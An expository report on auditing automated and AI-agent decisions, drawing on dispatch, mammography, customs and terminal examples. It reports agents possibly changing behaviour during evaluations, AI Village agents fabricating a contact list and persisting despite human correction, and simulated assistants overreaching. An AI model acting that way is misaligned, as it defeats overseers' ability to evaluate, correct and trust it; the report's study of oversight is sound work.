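If a freight forwarder saves $2,000 by declaring oxidiser as ordinary cargo and would lose $18,000 in fines and business if caught, auditing more than 10% of its declarations makes the lie unprofitable. If the loss were $198,000, the threshold would fall to 1%. If auditors recognise only 80% of the false declarations they check, the 10% threshold rises to 12.5%.

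A fixed threshold doesn't deter people who can stay below it. If an employee knows that nobody examines payments under $5,000, even a huge penalty won't make a $4,900 fraud unprofitable for her. Auditing a small random share of those payments would create some chance of an audit, so a large enough penalty could deter her.

Audits can also deter cheating so well that they find nothing. Managers may then cut them to save money, which makes cheating profitable again. In the simplest inspection games, the inspector chooses at random whether to audit and the other party chooses at random whether to cheat, so some cheating continues. An inspector who can commit to an announced audit rate does better. The terminal could write a 10% rate into its contracts with freight forwarders and keep to it even after years without a violation.

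None of this applies to a software fault. A program that confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius gains nothing from the mistake and won't correct itself to avoid a fine, so an audit can only detect the fault after it has done some damage. Reid and colleagues note that an AI system also cannot be sanctioned or held answerable for its actions. But the firm that sells or operates an AI agent might test it more thoroughly if each error an audit found cost the firm money.

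The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during evaluations. A terminal can reduce this risk by waiting until actions have taken effect before choosing which to audit, because the agent can then no longer respond to the choice. Seeded tests, which give the agent artificial cases, are more vulnerable because those cases may look different from real work.

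### What a log has to hold

An audit depends on what the software recorded at the time. Suppose an auditor picks one of the terminal's slot changes from three weeks ago. If the log shows only that a container moved to block 7 at 14:10, she can't tell whether the move was right.

She first needs the hazard class, weight, departure time and neighbouring containers as the software had them at 14:10. The current records may show a hazard class that somebody has since corrected. She also needs to know where each input came from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

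Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents that were organising an event in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and after that every agent that came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A log entry recording that an agent had found the file would have been accurate, but an auditor would also have needed the entry showing that another agent had created it empty.

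The log should also record which permission allowed the action and which agent used it. For example, if a manager gave the planning agent extra rights during a storm, the auditor could then identify the moves that relied on them. Reid and colleagues want each running copy of an agent to have its own identifier, because two copies of the same model may have different instructions or access. They also want each identifier to lead to a named person responsible for that agent.

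An action's risk score and the threshold in force matter as much for unreviewed actions as for reviewed ones. Suppose the terminal normally reviews scores above 0.7 but raised the threshold to 0.9 during the storm. A wrong move that scored 0.8 would normally have gone to a person, which suggests the change of threshold was at fault. A wrong move with a score of 0.1 would have gone unreviewed under either threshold, which suggests a problem with the model. With enough audited actions, the auditor can also check whether wrong actions score higher than right ones. If some actions were more likely than others to be selected for audit, the log should also record each action's chance of selection, because the auditor needs it to weight her results.

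Finally, related actions need a shared job number or some other link. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents jointly approving an incorrect payment, with logs too fragmented to show which one caused the error. Better records solve only part of this problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record is incomplete from cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Sometimes there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

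One proposed test of whether the records are good enough in practice starts with a sample of completed jobs. Reviewers try to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. Managers then measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they took, and which handoffs between agents the reviewers missed. A terminal could run this test without waiting for an accident.

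Agents shouldn't be able to alter the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records.

### How financial auditors add up small errors

Financial auditors have long dealt with errors that are individually too small to matter. They set a materiality level, which is roughly the size of error that could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. Under International Standard on Auditing 450, they list the errors they find, apart from clearly trivial ones, and consider whether the uncorrected errors are material individually or together. If the level is $1 million, twelve uncorrected errors that each overstate profit by $90,000 are material together, because they total $1.08 million.

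Auditors also plan their tests around an amount lower than the materiality level, to leave room for errors they haven't found. When they test a sample, they use the errors they find to estimate the errors in everything the sample represents. If the terminal's planner found two wrong moves in a month's 900 checks, with total losses of $400, the same rate across the month's 270,000 slot changes would mean 600 wrong moves and $120,000 in losses. A manager who saw only the two corrected moves would probably think the problem was fixed.

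A port would have to adapt the method because not all its losses are financial. A misplaced container can delay a ship or bring two dangerous cargoes together, and even a large number of harmless misplacements is not equivalent to one fire. A running list of errors would work better if the terminal grouped them by cause and type of harm and set a separate limit for each group. Financial auditors similarly treat some small errors as material because of their nature, such as one that hides a breach of a loan agreement.

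Even a complete list of errors would leave out losses caused by actions that were each correct. In the earlier example, none of the 300 slot choices that blocked the terminal's gate was an error. To find that kind of loss, the planner would have to sample places and times as well as actions, perhaps by reviewing everything the software did near the gate on a randomly chosen afternoon.

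## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

The example assumes that the imagined terminal's reviewers catch 80% of the wrong actions they see. Experiments with real reviewers have found other rates, many of them lower. They also show that a correct warning does not always change a person's decision. The closest experiments took place in ambulance dispatch centres, where researchers randomly showed or hid a machine-learning model's output.

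### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a dispatcher who recognises it quickly can tell the caller how to give chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a machine-learning model could help dispatchers recognise these cases. The model analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, the system could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

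Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The system randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups, and showed dispatchers the alert in one group but hid it in the other. After exclusions, mostly of false alarms, 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests remained. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.15). In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest.

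Across all the calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests, while the dispatchers it was meant to help recognised 77.5%. If dispatchers in the alert group had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 22 more arrests.

The trial doesn't prove that alerts are useless. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged cardiac arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every one. Based on the trial's counts, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

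### Why a correct alert can change nothing

About 82% of the alerts were false. Only 0.7% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even a low rate of false alarms among the other calls produced far more alerts than the arrests did. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have sent 1,519 extra ambulances and recognised 54 more arrests, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often another patient would have to wait.

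Many of the correct alerts were also redundant, because most dispatchers soon recognised the arrest anyway. On average, they did so 20 seconds after the alert when it was shown to them and 22 seconds after when it was hidden.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool didn't explain its predictions, so dispatchers had no quick way to tell a correct alert from a false one during a call. Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have given dispatchers more training. The trial can't show which of these causes mattered most because it didn't vary the false-alarm rate, the explanation or the training.

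Dispatchers may also have had trouble with the same calls as the model. They recognised more than 90% of the flagged arrests in the trial but only 77.5% of all arrests, which suggests that the arrests the model missed were hard for people too, although the trial's exclusions could account for some of the gap. Both relied on the same telephone conversation. A duty officer who reads the same manifest as an AI agent would have a similar problem.

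The researchers could count the arrests that the model missed, because Denmark's cardiac-arrest registry includes cases whether or not software flagged them. The imagined terminal has no such registry for containers in the wrong yard slot.

### Ranking patients when ambulances are short

A Swedish trial had a more encouraging result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one available ambulance. Its machine-learning model developed from risk scores that Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues had tested on ambulance and hospital records in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019). At two dispatch centres, the system either marked the patient with the highest score or calculated the scores and hid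 them.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient in the worst condition, judged by the vital signs the crew later measured. Ties also counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time without the scores and 68.3% with them, across 1,245 such situations. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the scores and 54.0% when they couldn't.

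The Swedish dispatchers may have followed this model more closely because they had to choose a patient anyway. Following the score had no downside for them and sent the same number of ambulances, whereas acting on an alert in Copenhagen meant making an extra response that would usually have been a mistake.

The system also coloured its marking red or orange to show whether the model's confidence was high or low. If dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have been right in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence cases. But they followed it about equally often in both, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time, so showing reviewers a confidence level evidently doesn't ensure that they will use it.

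Spangler and colleagues then calculated the effect of using the model's decisions in high-confidence cases and the dispatchers' decisions in the rest. About 71.8% of decisions would have been correct, almost the same as the 72.2% from following the model every time. This is close to a test of an escalation threshold, but it was calculated after the event, and the software never sent an ambulance without a dispatcher.

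The main result is also fragile. The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63. Some vital signs were missing, and whether the result is statistically significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill them in. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the request when the system hid the scores, since more of the excluded attempts came from the group with hidden scores.

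### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

Neither dispatch trial varied how often reviewers encountered an error in the model's output. Psychologists have studied the effect of how often targets appear in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also lists later experiments that found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

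Expertise doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport security officers. Targets in real screening are also rare, which makes them easier to miss. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. At the imagined terminal, 0.6% of the reviewed actions are wrong.

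Researchers have proposed that people miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or because they stop searching too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants on searches in which a target was present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people search differently depending on whether they learned how common targets are from experience or from instructions. A memo telling the duty officer to expect more errors might therefore have less effect than the officer finding some.

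An escalation threshold determines how rare errors are in the review queue. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and scores their risk very accurately. With a high threshold, reviewers receive 150 actions, 75 of them wrong. With a low threshold, they receive 9,500 actions, 95 of them wrong. If reviewers missed errors at the laboratory rates, they would catch about 70 with the high threshold and 67 with the low one, even though the low threshold would have them examine more than 60 times as many actions.

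With a poor risk score, the low threshold would work much better, because the high one would leave most of the errors outside the queue. Miss rates from visual search also may not apply to someone reading a permit. But the cost rule treats *d*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, as fixed, and these experiments suggest that *d* falls as the threshold falls, even if the operator hires enough reviewers to keep the time per file the same.

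Random audits have the same weakness, because a planner may well overlook a wrong slot change that comes up only about once every 17 days.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening is the largest in which a score decided how much human attention each case received. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In one group of the trial, a machine-learning model gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

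The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less mammogram reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed, so the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI support and 93 without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without.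 The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that test but did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally rare among healthy women.

MASAI therefore supports moving reviewers' time from low-scored cases to high-scored ones. It doesn't support leaving low-scored cases unreviewed, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas no one reviews the terminal's slot changes. MASAI also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the marks on the images, which may have helped radiologists reading alone find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

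ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, came closer to removing radiologists. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). But in this paired trial, radiologists read the same examinations as the AI, so women didn't depend on the software alone.

The score can also miss cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the model on past examinations. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure was about 45% with both versions, so more than half of them would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A software update can also change which cases cross a threshold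 even if the threshold stays the same.

MASAI compared one threshold with ordinary double reading, not with other thresholds. No known trial has varied an escalation threshold in a port, dispatch centre or logistics firm. A terminal could run such a trial by randomly assigning each day a high or low threshold, then having a separate team check a random sample of all actions from both kinds of day.

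### Approving an AI agent's actions

Experiments on AI agents are newer and smaller. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

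The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table gives the results.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked | Average time spent |
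|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 10.9 | 67% | 40% | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

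That comparison may be biased. Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited more people only for the group with rules. People who chose "never" also saw fewer prompts, so those who saw more may have been more permissive to begin with.

The model's filter raised the share of prompts that described excessive actions from 39% to 70%. Participants blocked slightly fewer excessive actions, though the difference could be due to chance, whereas the visual-search experiments suggest they should have made fewer mistakes. Judging overreach may differ from finding a hidden target, because each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants could see the $12 travel insurance and had to decide whether they wanted it. Among people who had to review every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that the user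 was travelling. No real money or messages were involved, and some participants may have liked the suggestions.

The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor AI agents and repair their mistakes in multi-step tasks. People finished 13.54% faster when the agent stopped for confirmation at points chosen by a mathematical model than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the stops. Someone who checks only at the end may have to redo every step after an early mistake, and at a terminal the truck may already have left.

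None of these experiments measures how reviewers perform late in a long shift, and no experiment has turned up that followed people approving agents' actions through whole working days. Yan's participants spent about two minutes on their decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tired reviewer to compare a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and finds that more escalation can make the outcome worse. Surveys and user reports suggest that fatigue is real. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of 290 user reports.

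### Planted errors

Researchers have also planted errors to measure how many reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026) describes software in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. Experts checking the software's ratings caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They rarely revised their own ratings after noticing a problem, so studies need to measure error detection and correction separately.

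Reviewers miss errors in human work at similar rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientists reviewed papers containing deliberate errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly.

A catch rate of 44% wouldn't change which actions the imagined terminal should review, because temperature changes and dangerous-goods releases would still be well above the break-even point. But the expected loss from errors the reviewers miss would rise from $216,000 to about $605,000 a day. And if reviewers wrongly stopped 10% of correct actions, they would block about 99 correct actions a day and fewer than three wrong ones. Staff would soon learn that a blocked action was usually fine, much as Copenhagen's dispatchers could learn that an alert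 was usually false.

Seeded errors could also make reviewers more alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an improvement from probe trials, the nearest laboratory equivalent. To make 10% of the terminal's daily queue wrong, managers would have to add about 104 false files to the 1,000 real ones, which would give reviewers a lot more to read. The software would also have to stop any seeded release that the duty officer approved, or a dangerous container could leave the terminal because of the test.

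If the terminal stopped adding so many errors, the officer's catch rate would probably fall again, and the figure from the test would be too high. Seeding a few errors at a time avoids most of this distortion but takes longer. If she caught 80 of 100 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be from about 71% to 87%, and seeding those 100 errors at two a week would take nearly a year.

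## Evidence from ports and customs

Experiments on dispatchers and radiologists test how people handle the cases they are given. Customs records can also provide evidence about cargo that software ranked as safe, because officers inspect some of it anyway. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used its Automated Targeting System (ATS) to score the risk of incoming cargo since 1999, but officers choose which cargo to examine.

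### How ATS sorts containers

ATS scores shipments using weighted rules. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012), each rule checks for a risk factor, such as a missing address or a possible match between the importer and a known offender. If the factor is present, ATS adds the rule's weight to the shipment's total score, which CBP classes as low, medium or high risk.

The real weights are secret, but an invented example shows how they work. A missing address adds 10 points, a past violation adds 40, and a total of 50 counts as high risk. A past offender who forgets an address therefore reaches the threshold, while a first-time smuggler with complete paperwork scores zero.

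Officers must review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They must also hold high-risk shipments for examination unless further research shows that the risk is lower. They decide which shipments below the high-risk threshold to examine. Five of the six targeting units that GAO visited ran searches to make sure someone looked at the data on every shipment, whatever its score, so a low-scoring shipment could get a brief human review at one port and none at another.

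Examination usually starts with an X-ray or gamma-ray image. If the image shows something odd, officers may unpack the container (GAO, *Maritime Cargo Security*, 2025). In fiscal year 2011, CBP imaged about 550,000 of the 13.4 million containers that arrived by sea, or 4.13%. Nearly all containers also pass through radiation detectors, regardless of their score.

The share is far smaller for air cargo. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* cites a GAO estimate that targeting selects less than 0.5% of shipments for manual review, and that CBP places a temporary hold on 0.0001%, or one in a million. CBP says the figure is low because most air cargo comes from known, high-volume shippers, which may be right, but a system that missed most threats would also produce very few holds.

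A high score doesn't guarantee a review either. FreightWaves also describes an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. The audit found that airlines sometimes carried high-risk shipments in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 before resolving all of CBP's queries. In a report on sea cargo, GAO traced selected high-risk shipments from fiscal year 2013 that records listed as neither examined nor waived.

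### Most detected threats had not scored high

According to GAO, only 6.3% of the shipments in which examiners found a potential threat between summer 2011 and spring 2012 had scored as high risk, and the rest had scored medium or low. Among examined shipments without a threat, 3.6% had scored high.

A shipment with a potential threat was more likely to have a high score than a harmless one, but less than twice as likely. If 1,000 of 100,000 examined shipments had contained a threat, 63 of those and about 3,560 of the harmless ones would have scored high. Officers who opened only the high-scoring shipments would have missed the other 937 threats.

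Officers found every threat in the calculation, so these figures don't mean that CBP as a whole missed 93.7% of threats. Presumably, officers often found threats because they looked beyond the score. They search company records, recall recent seizures and know what normally arrives at their port. Some officers told GAO that further automation could reduce the use of that expertise.

Nobody had found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container, so the calculation also relies on a consulting firm's count of shipments with materials or behaviour that the firm thought resembled such a threat. An earlier version of the rules had identified about 20% of these cases, but CBP had changed how it measured them, so GAO could not tell whether the rules had become worse.

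The selective-labels problem probably makes the 6.3% too high. Officers were supposed to hold nearly all high-scored shipments but left most low-scored ones unopened, so any threats they missed were mostly in the low and medium groups. Counting those threats would lower the share that scored high.

When CBP changed the rules in early 2011, it estimated how many shipments each version would send for examination, but not which version would find more threats. It then took 18 months to measure the new version's accuracy. In terms of the cost rule, CBP had estimated the total cost of review but not the loss that review would prevent. The rules had already affected workload in fiscal year 2008, when an update sent fewer shipments for mandatory examination. Officers did not choose enough extra shipments to make up the difference, and CBP missed its target for scanning containers.

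CBP agreed in 2012 to compare versions by accuracy and to set performance targets. GAO found in 2025 that the department had not fully assessed how well its overall approach to securing ships and cargo works.

### Random examinations and missing denominators

American customs officers used random selection before ATS existed. GAO's *Customs Automation* (1989) describes an earlier system that recommended shipments for intensive examination at random, by risk criteria and by whether the importer was new. In 2004, GAO recommended a random sample that officers could not waive, so that CBP could compare the sample's results with those of ATS.

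CBP's Compliance Measurement Program draws such a sample from customs entries, and GAO judged the sampling statistically valid. But in 2006, CBP still had no automated way to compare the random examinations with the targeted ones, so it could not readily use the random ones to measure what ATS missed. CBP did not introduce a system for recording examination findings until March 2008, four years after the recommendation.

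Some ports also scan containers at fixed intervals, such as every seventh one off a ship. This includes low-scored containers, but a dock worker who knew the count could predict which ones would be scanned and avoid them. By May 2007, CBP had also tested the ATS software on about 26,000 mock shipments. Such tests can show whether a rule works as intended, but not how often real smugglers do something its authors never thought of.

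An audit also needs records of the inspections that found nothing. According to HSToday, a security news site, an inspector-general report on international mail found that officers sometimes examined parcels the targeting system had not selected, but formally recorded their actions only if they seized something. An auditor who saw 12 seizures in such records could not tell whether officers had opened 200 parcels and seized 6% of them, or opened 20,000 and seized 0.06%.

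Seizure records can also omit the reason for the search. According to *IPR Enforcement Efforts Need Improvement, CBP Told*, a summary of another inspector-general report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP lacked data on how it had identified 99% of its seizures of goods that infringed intellectual property. It therefore couldn't know how many its targeting had found.

### Trusted traders

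CBP also reduces inspections for companies that join a voluntary security programme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism. Specialists check a member's security practices and check them again every four years. Members brought in more than 51% of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that 480 members, about 4% of the total, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, or about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain. This low share may not mean that members are much safer than other companies, because they are inspected less often and any smuggling is therefore less likely to be found.

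If members and other companies sent equal numbers of shipments and smuggled equally often, but CBP opened 1% of members' shipments and 5% of the others, members would account for 17% of detected incidents. The actual figure is 1%, which suggests that members are less risky, not just inspected less often. But the 51% is a share of value, not of shipments, and CBP's incident data leave out some cases, including those that members report themselves.

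The programme resembles persistent trust grants in AI agent systems, and it has the same weakness if nobody withdraws the trust. In one case, CBP took no enforcement action after an incident involving a member in 2021, and the member was involved in dozens more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later.

### Setting aside some inspections to learn

The ATS audits examined weighted rules. Machine-learning models have an additional problem because they are trained on the results of the inspections they select. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a few random inspections would help.

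One customs simulation used import records from three unnamed African countries whose officers had inspected nearly everything, so the outcome was known even for goods that a model would have let through. The simulation started with a month of records and then cut inspections by ten percentage points a week, from 100% of imports to 10%. Each week the model selected goods to inspect, received the officers' findings for those goods only, and was retrained.

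One version always chose the goods with the highest fraud scores. Another chose 90% of its inspections that way and the rest at random, so it randomly inspected about 1% of all imports. The table shows the extra duty each version collected near the end of the simulation, as a share of what a perfect selector could have collected with the same number of inspections.

| Country | Import records | Share fraudulent | Highest scores only | 90% highest scores, 10% random |
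|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 1.64% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 4.12% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 8.16% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, the random inspections did not reduce overall performance and may have improved it slightly. In country T, the version without random inspections repeatedly lost much of its accuracy, even as its training data grew, while the version that included them stayed stable. Trade there had changed. Two countries were the main suppliers of one type of product in 2015, but a third dominated after 2017. A model that selects only goods that already look suspicious for inspection may never learn that a new source is risky.

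The random inspections found little fraud. A version that chose every inspection at random collected only 11.1% of the possible duty in country T. The benefit came mainly from applying what the model learned from them to the other 90% of inspections.

Kim and colleagues also tried choosing varied goods for which the model's predictions were uncertain as the exploratory 10%. This raised the result in country T only from 56.7% to 57.6%. It could also make auditing harder, because auditors can estimate the fraud rate among all imports directly from a random sample but not from a sample of uncertain cases.

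The simulation treated the officers' findings as correct, so any fraud they had missed counted as honest trade. It relied on old records, so it couldn't show how importers might react to a new selection method. It also assumed that 10% of goods were inspected, while most customs offices inspect about 1% to 5%. The dramatic result came from only one of the three countries, so it shows that ignoring low-scored goods can be disastrous, not that it usually is.

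*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a mathematical study of insurance claims, supports the general point. It shows that always investigating the most suspicious cases can prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud, and it proposes choosing cases at random but giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. The IBS Data Science Group, which includes some of Kim's team, later worked on adjusting the share of exploratory inspections according to how much trade has changed.

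An earlier version of the customs model entered a pilot at two Nigerian ports in 2020. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reports the developers' claim that it detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. This figure measures the return on inspections, not how much fraud went through uninspected.

The hypothetical terminal couldn't copy the 90–10 split unchanged, because each random check of a slot change would replace a temperature review worth about $80. A customs office loses much less by skipping inspections of the least suspicious shipments.

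### Parcels under $800

Until 2025, the United States let most parcels worth $800 or less enter free of duty. This threshold was set by law, not software, but its purpose was much like that of the cost rule. The statute allowed the exemption to avoid "expense and inconvenience to the Government disproportionate to the amount of revenue" it would otherwise collect. Congress set the limit at $1 in 1938 and raised it to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016.

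Customs officers could still open and inspect parcels that were exempt from duty, and laws on drugs, counterfeits and product safety still applied. But exempt parcels typically received less scrutiny than other imports, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Is Protecting the United States' National Security* (2025).

Parcels entering under the de minimis exemption also arrived with less information. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026), the rule that made the suspension indefinite for parcels sent outside the post, explains that many needed only a manifest or a bill of lading. Those documents often failed to identify the sender, the final recipient or the contents, but an officer still had to decide whether to release each parcel.

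Exempt shipments rose from 139 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in fiscal year 2024. Spending ten seconds on each of that year's shipments would have required about 1,900 full-time staff, and ten seconds is hardly enough to judge a vague description. CBP introduced a voluntary electronic entry that collected more data in 2019, but until 2024 it allowed shippers to file the data up to 15 days after arrival. By then the parcel could have reached its buyer, so officers could use the data only for after-the-fact review.

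The higher limit only partly explains the growth, which CBP also attributes to online shopping, the pandemic and its own electronic entry system. Most parcels were worth far less than the threshold. Supply Chain Dive, a trade news site, puts the total value of exempt goods in 2024 at $64.6 billion, which works out at about $48 per shipment.

That average relies on declared values, which may be false. U.S. Customs and Border Protection writes that many exempt shipments were probably undervalued, but this is a belief rather than an error rate, and the agency was arguing for a change in the rules. But *GraphFC* (2023), a study of machine learning for customs, does call undervaluation the most common type of customs fraud.

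Splitting an order is another way to stay under a threshold. The law was meant to prevent this by applying the $800 limit to everything one person imported in one day. But customs software can add up a buyer's parcels only if it can identify the buyer. A $2,400 order sent in three parcels, each listing a different recipient or none, would look like three exempt imports.

Under the exemption, the attention a parcel received also depended on its price, which is a poor measure of some kinds of harm. A parcel declared at $40 can contain fentanyl. A review threshold based on unpaid duty might make sense for a cheap shirt but be badly wrong for drugs declared at the same value.

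President Trump suspended the de minimis exemption for most imports, effective 29 August 2025. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law he had used does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not address the exemption, and he kept the suspension in place. On 24 June 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection wrote the suspension into its regulations. *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) covers goods sent by post.

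By mid-December 2025, the government had collected more than $1 billion in duty on over 246 million low-cost shipments, or about $4 each, which would rarely pay for a person's review. But at that rate, 1.36 billion parcels would owe about $5.5 billion a year. This estimate is rough because tariffs have changed since and buyers order less when they have to pay duty. Postal shipments to the United States fell by 81% on the day the exemption ended, as Baertlein reported in *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free* (2025).

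The change makes shippers use an ordinary customs entry, so CBP should receive better data on each parcel, but officers won't necessarily open more parcels. To measure the effect on safety, CBP would have to inspect random samples of low-value parcels under both systems and compare the share containing something illegal. Total seizures alone wouldn't show the effect, because they also depend on how many parcels officers open.

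The European Union separated duty from other controls more clearly. It exempted consignments worth up to €150 from customs duty, but since July 2021 sellers or buyers have owed value-added tax on commercial imports of any value, and even these low-value consignments have needed an electronic declaration. In December 2025, EU governments agreed to charge a flat €3 duty on items in these consignments from July 2026.

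### Exceptions at the terminal

Software at container terminals usually refers a job to a person when it can't finish it. Staff call these cases exceptions. Examples include the trouble tickets at Port Houston's gate and the last inches of a container's movement, which remote operators complete at some automated US terminals.

The number of exceptions limits how many machines one operator can supervise. If each crane needs help six times an hour and each request takes two minutes, five cranes fill the operator's whole hour. Four cranes would leave some slack, although requests would sometimes arrive together and one would have to wait. If better software halved the number of requests per crane, the operator could supervise eight cranes with the same workload as four before.

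The calculation counts only problems that the software detects, so it doesn't show that the eight cranes are safe to leave alone between requests. A crane that puts a container in the wrong slot without detecting the error sends no request, so a terminal could double the number of cranes per operator without learning anything about such errors.

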